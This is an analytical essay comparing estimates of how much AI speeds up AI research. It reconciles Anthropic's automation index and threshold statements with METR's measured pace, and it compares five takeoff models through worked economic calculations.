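In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". I agree, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

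In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The August statement also seems to use a different baseline from METR's. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the factor of 2 compares the speed of research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compares the pace of progress with that of an earlier period. In the table above, software progress that is 2.5 times its old pace after six months is about 3.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. One ratio can therefore be above 2 while the other is below it.

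Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model, while the November 10 determination covers where the company expects its research to go.

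The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress. The November announcement is therefore weak evidence that overall progress had already doubled, and it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

### The threefold acceleration that METR asked forecasters about

In 2025, METR used a stricter definition in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress would have to average three times its 2018–2024 rate for two years.

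The question covered growth from any source, including bigger training runs, whether or not AI caused it. In principle, a panel of experts would judge how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt them to the extra compute. The measure didn't rely on an index of benchmark scores.

The table compares the definitions. The last column is based on Cotra's equal weights and the assumption that training compute keeps growing at its old pace. It leaves out the correction for harder problems.

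| Definition | Baseline | Labor uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| Double the researchers' productivity | The same people without AI | 2x |
| Double the pace of software research | The same research without AI | 4x |
| Double overall progress (Anthropic's threshold) | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate, without much AI help | 6.3x to 9x |
| Triple overall progress (METR's forecasting question) | 2018 to 2024 | 16x to 25x |

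The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median rose only to 20.5%. The sample was tiny, and some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are only rough guides.

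METR's 2026 finding makes the threefold acceleration more likely than it seemed then, but the different baselines prevent a direct comparison. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already one and a half times as fast as in 2018 to 2024, doubling that pace would triple the older rate. If it was no faster, Anthropic would still be well short of tripling it. The definition also requires two years, so one year at either pace doesn't satisfy it.

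## The same automation run through both kinds of model

Anthropic's automation index gives a share, and METR's assessment gives a speedup. Comparing them requires converting one into the other, and the calculations below do so in both directions.

### From half the tasks to a pace of progress

Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and supplies ten times as much labor as the human researchers, who get no additional chips. Suppose also that software accounts for half of all AI progress and that training compute grows at its old rate. The table below applies the CES function to the tasks, then converts labor uplift into software progress with the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa used.

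| | Strict complements | Elasticity 0.61 | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor uplift | 2x | 4.3x | 6.3x |
| Software progress | 1.5x | 2.2x | 2.8x |
| Overall capability growth | 1.2x | 1.6x | 1.9x |

A year of progress at the old pace would take almost ten months with strict complements and a little over six with Cobb-Douglas.

The values in the columns get closer together from top to bottom because each step adds an input that AI labor doesn't increase, first experiment compute and then training compute. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 3.2 for labor but only 1.5 for overall growth. Inferring the labor uplift from a measured pace reverses this, so a small error in the pace becomes a large error in the uplift.

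The top row is based on the assumption that adding workers helps as much as speeding them up. If research output instead grew with the square root of the workforce, the labor uplifts would be 1.4x and 2.5x at the two extremes, and overall growth would be 1.1x and 1.3x. The assumption about added workers matters about as much as the elasticity between tasks.

### The same half in different models

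The next table applies the example to four of the five models, as closely as each one allows. The example can't be applied to Forethought's model, because that model starts when AI already does everything.

| Model | How half the tasks enter the model | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | AI does half of all tasks in the economy, and research gets a fixed fraction of the larger output | 1.1x |
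| AI Futures Model | AI does all the coding, and research taste stays the same | 1.6x |
| Davidson's model | AI does half of research tasks, with an elasticity of 0.67 between tasks | 2.3x |
| AI 2027 | A superhuman coder does all the coding | 5x, stated directly |

The figures for the AI Futures Model and AI 2027 assume that coding made up half of research before AI. The figure for Davidson's model uses the exponent of 0.55 instead of his own limits on experiments.

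AI 2027's figure is higher partly because its superhuman coder supplies about 900 times the human labor rather than ten times. With that much labor, the general formula gives software progress of 1.5x for strict complements and 9.5x for Cobb-Douglas, so the stated 5x is well within the range. GATE's figure is low because automation in that model helps research only by funding more of it, and no plausible amount of AI labor would bring the result near 5x.

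### When the share reaches 100%

The table below gives the labor uplift for two companies as their automated shares rise. One has ten times as much AI labor as human labor, and the other has 1,000 times as much. People go back to automated tasks wherever AI labor is scarce.

| Tasks AI can do | 10x AI labor, strict complements | 10x AI labor, Cobb-Douglas | 1,000x AI labor, strict complements | 1,000x AI labor, Cobb-Douglas |
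|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 6.3x | 2x | 63x |
| 90% | 10x | 11x | 10x | 694x |
| 99% | 11x | 11x | 100x | 987x |
| 100% | 11x | 11x | 1,001x | 1,001x |

Once AI can do every task, the elasticity between tasks no longer matters. Both companies have a share of 100%, but one has about 90 times the labor uplift of the other. The share also changes little during the final jump in uplift. With strict complements and 1,000 times as much AI labor, automating the last 1% of tasks raises the uplift tenfold.

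AI labor then keeps growing. If software efficiency doubles four times, the same chips can run 16 times as many AI researchers, so the first company's uplift rises from 11x to 161x while its share stays at 100%. How much this speeds up research depends on experiment compute. With the exponent of 0.55, software progress would go from 3.7 to 16 times its old pace, but with Davidson's manufacturing-based elasticity of 0.71 between labor and compute, it could never exceed 5.7 times that pace. Forecasters therefore need a measure other than task share from this point on.

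The elasticity between tasks can also matter less in a full simulation than at a fixed share of automated tasks. Epoch AI found that growth in GATE's first five years usually still accelerated massively, even with much stricter bottlenecks between tasks. This is probably because the planner is certain about full automation.

### What could lie behind a multiplier of 5

AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder a software progress multiplier of 5. With the exponent of 0.55, this requires a labor uplift of about 18.7x. Each row below produces that uplift. The last column shows how the multiplier changes if the company doubles its AI labor and keeps everything else the same.

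| Tasks AI can do | Elasticity between tasks | AI labor, relative to human labor | Multiplier after AI labor doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 87x | 6.0x |
| 75% | 1 | 23x | 6.7x |
| 75% | 0.61 | 50x | 5.6x |
| 95% | Near 0 | 18x | 5.2x |
| 100% | Any | 18x | 7.2x |

Two people can therefore agree on a 5x multiplier while one thinks AI does half the work and the other thinks it does all of it. They would also disagree about what to do next, because more chips for running AI researchers are almost useless in the fourth row until AI learns the remaining tasks, whereas the same chips make software progress 44% faster in the last row.

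The exponent is another source of ambiguity. A multiplier of 5 would require a labor uplift of 10x if the exponent were 0.7 and 214x if it were 0.3. With strict complements, those uplifts correspond to automated shares of at least 90% and 99.5%, respectively.

None of the rows describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at their figure. Some of the gain they counted comes from wasting less compute, and this calculation would wrongly treat that gain as additional labor.

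Kwa makes a backward inference of this kind, saying that a labor uplift of about 3.5x basically requires AI to have automated more than 90% of coding. This follows if coding was half of the work, coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and coding tasks are strict complements of one another. Coding then has to become about 12 (3.5 squared) times faster, which is possible only if people still do less than about 8% of it. If coding was two-thirds of the work, automating 85% of it would be enough. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on all three assumptions, and a different elasticity would also change the answer.

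### Can 26% and a doubled pace both be right?

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Suppose it did all of this work instantly and gave no help with anything else. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, and the 26% is a share of the hours the work would take people without AI, labor uplift is at most 1/0.74, or 1.35x. An uplift of 1.35x would make software progress about 1.2 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

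METR estimated a pace of about 2x. Cotra calculated that this pace would have required a labor uplift of 4x to 9x at the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10x by November. The uncertainty in METR's figure doesn't fully explain the difference. If the true pace was 1.3x, which is at the low end of what METR says wouldn't surprise it, and AI caused 80% of the increase, labor uplift would still have to be 1.7x to 2x. Of the alternative estimates, only those near the minimum of 1.1x fit.

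The dates widen the gap. METR's faster period began in October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of the work as late as February. If the share rose linearly after that, it averaged about 13% between February and August, which limits the uplift to about 1.16x. Research also takes time to show up in a finished model, so the August share can't explain much of the progress measured by October.

One explanation is that Claude speeds up a lot of work it doesn't lead. About 65% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. The table shows how much faster people would have to do the AL3 work if AL4 work takes them no time and the remaining 9% gets no help.

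| Labor uplift | Speedup needed on work at AL3 |
|---|---|
| 2.4x | 2x |
| 4x | 4x |
| 6.3x | 9.5x |
| 9x | 31x |
| 10x | 65x |

A fourfold speedup on work at AL3 is believable. METR estimated speedups of 1.5x to 13x for its own staff using coding agents, though these were soft upper bounds. A speedup of 31x or 65x isn't believable when a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. But the largest figures depend heavily on the assumption that 9% of the work got no help. Anthropic said only that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. If 5% got no help, an uplift of 10x would require a speedup of 14x.

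Tasks may also substitute for one another, which would raise the 1.35x limit even if Claude helped only with the work it leads. With unlimited AI labor on 26% of tasks, the limit is 2.2x at Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61 and 5.9x at 0.83, the top of his range. Actual AI labor is limited, however. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If an agent hour were as productive as a researcher hour, and all six went to tasks Claude leads, the Cobb-Douglas formula would give 2.8x. Reaching 4x would take 23 agent hours per employee hour, and reaching 10x would take about 770.

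These two effects reinforce each other. If people also got through work at AL3 twice as fast, the 2.8x would become 4.4x. The 4.4x figure is somewhat too high, because some of the six hours must already have been spent on work at AL3. With strict complements, the same speedup gives only 2.4x.

The index and the growth rate also measure different things. Anthropic rates who does the work, regardless of how much the work is worth. If Claude suggests one idea that saves a month of failed experiments, the index may record marginal help with brainstorming. AI can also improve a new model without replacing any researcher, such as by generating training data or grading answers. METR's growth rate includes these gains, but AI 2027's multiplier leaves them out. Finally, METR measured well-specified tasks, and progress on those may have sped up more than progress in general.

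Errors in the data could also explain part of the gap. Under strict complements, a 4x uplift would require AI to do 75% of the work unaided. Claude's ratings would have to have missed about two-thirds of its own contribution, and a model judging another copy of itself seems more likely to overstate that contribution. An error in the growth rate is more plausible. If METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4x is right and AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the labor uplift would be 2x to 2.5x, about what people would achieve by completing work at AL3 twice as fast.

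The 26% and the doubled pace can therefore both be right, probably mainly because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, which is most of the work according to the index. This easily explains a labor uplift of 2x to 4x. Explaining an uplift of 10x also requires either a good deal of substitution between tasks or gains that neither the index nor labor uplift captures.

Either number would mislead a forecaster who used it alone. In Davidson's equations, automating 26% of research tasks raises research input by at most 2.5 times, which, with an exponent of 0.55, makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. The model would leave out much of the acceleration METR found. A model with stated speedups avoids this problem, and Mowshowitz puts the doubled pace several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. But on AI 2027's software-only scale, a doubling of overall progress corresponds to a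 speedup of 2.5x to 3x. Measured in doublings, that is 57% to 68% of the way from 1x to the superhuman coder's 5x, which doesn't necessarily mean that AI has mastered a similar fraction of what a superhuman coder must do.

### The five models compared

| Model | Input | What it calculates | Adoption | After full automation | Predicted takeoff | Main hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
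| Davidson's model | Effective compute needed for AI to do 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks | Investment, output and the speed of research | Immediate once AI can readily do a task and there is enough compute | AI labor keeps growing; Davidson expects AI far beyond people within a year | 3 years from 20% to 100% of tasks (Davidson's own median) | AI either does a task or gives no help with it |
| GATE | Effective compute needed for every task, and returns to investment | Spending on AI, automation and output | Immediate, but buying chips quickly is expensive | The planner stops training AI | AI able to do every task in 2034; gains spread over roughly a decade | Research gets no cheaper when AI does it |
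| AI 2027 | Stated multipliers and human-only times | Calendar time between milestones | Immediate | The multiplier rises from 25x to 2,000x | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Multipliers and human-only times are independent of each other |
| Forethought's model | Returns to software research, initial speedup and limits on software | Pace of software progress with fixed chips | Already complete | The whole model covers this period | 60% chance of more than 3 years of progress in under 1 year | A fixed stock of chips doesn't stop AI researchers from testing their ideas |
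| AI Futures Model | Growth of coding ability and research taste with effective compute | Speedups and dates of milestones | Immediate, apart from time for training runs | Research taste keeps improving | 5 years from Automated Coder to superintelligence (the model's median); 2 years (Lifland's own) | Research taste is one skill that grows steadily with effective compute |

Published comparisons mostly agree with the table. In his review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt says GATE covers considerations that Davidson's original model and the simpler models by Kokotajlo and Davidson leave out. The AI Futures Model notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model progress after full automation well.

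The AI Futures team's comparison describes Davidson's model and GATE as using the same method, in which the share of research tasks that AI automates determines how much goes into research. That is true of Davidson's model but not of GATE, as Kokotajlo and Lifland had themselves noted in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, so the table treats the two models differently.

The team also criticizes Forethought's unit of measurement. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into more parallel workers, which the team considers much less natural than measuring the quality of research taste.

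The "3 years" and "1 year" in the table are misleading to compare because they cover different stretches of progress. Davidson's three years end when AI can do every task, which is later than AI 2027's starting point. AI 2027's middle values put superintelligence about half a year after AI can do all of AI research, and Davidson allows up to a year from AGI to AI that far surpasses people. These forecasts are much closer together than three years and one year. The AI Futures Model's forecast for this stretch is less certain. In some simulations the stretch lasts months, and in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

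The models also differ on whether a fast takeoff is likely to come early. In Davidson's model, narrowing only the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks makes takeoff faster but AGI later. In the AI Futures Model, fast takeoffs tend to come early. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in research taste alone shorten each doubling of the speedup at least as much as in AI 2027. That share rises to 35% among simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Part of this pattern comes from the team's assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure the pattern is right, because if automated coding comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.
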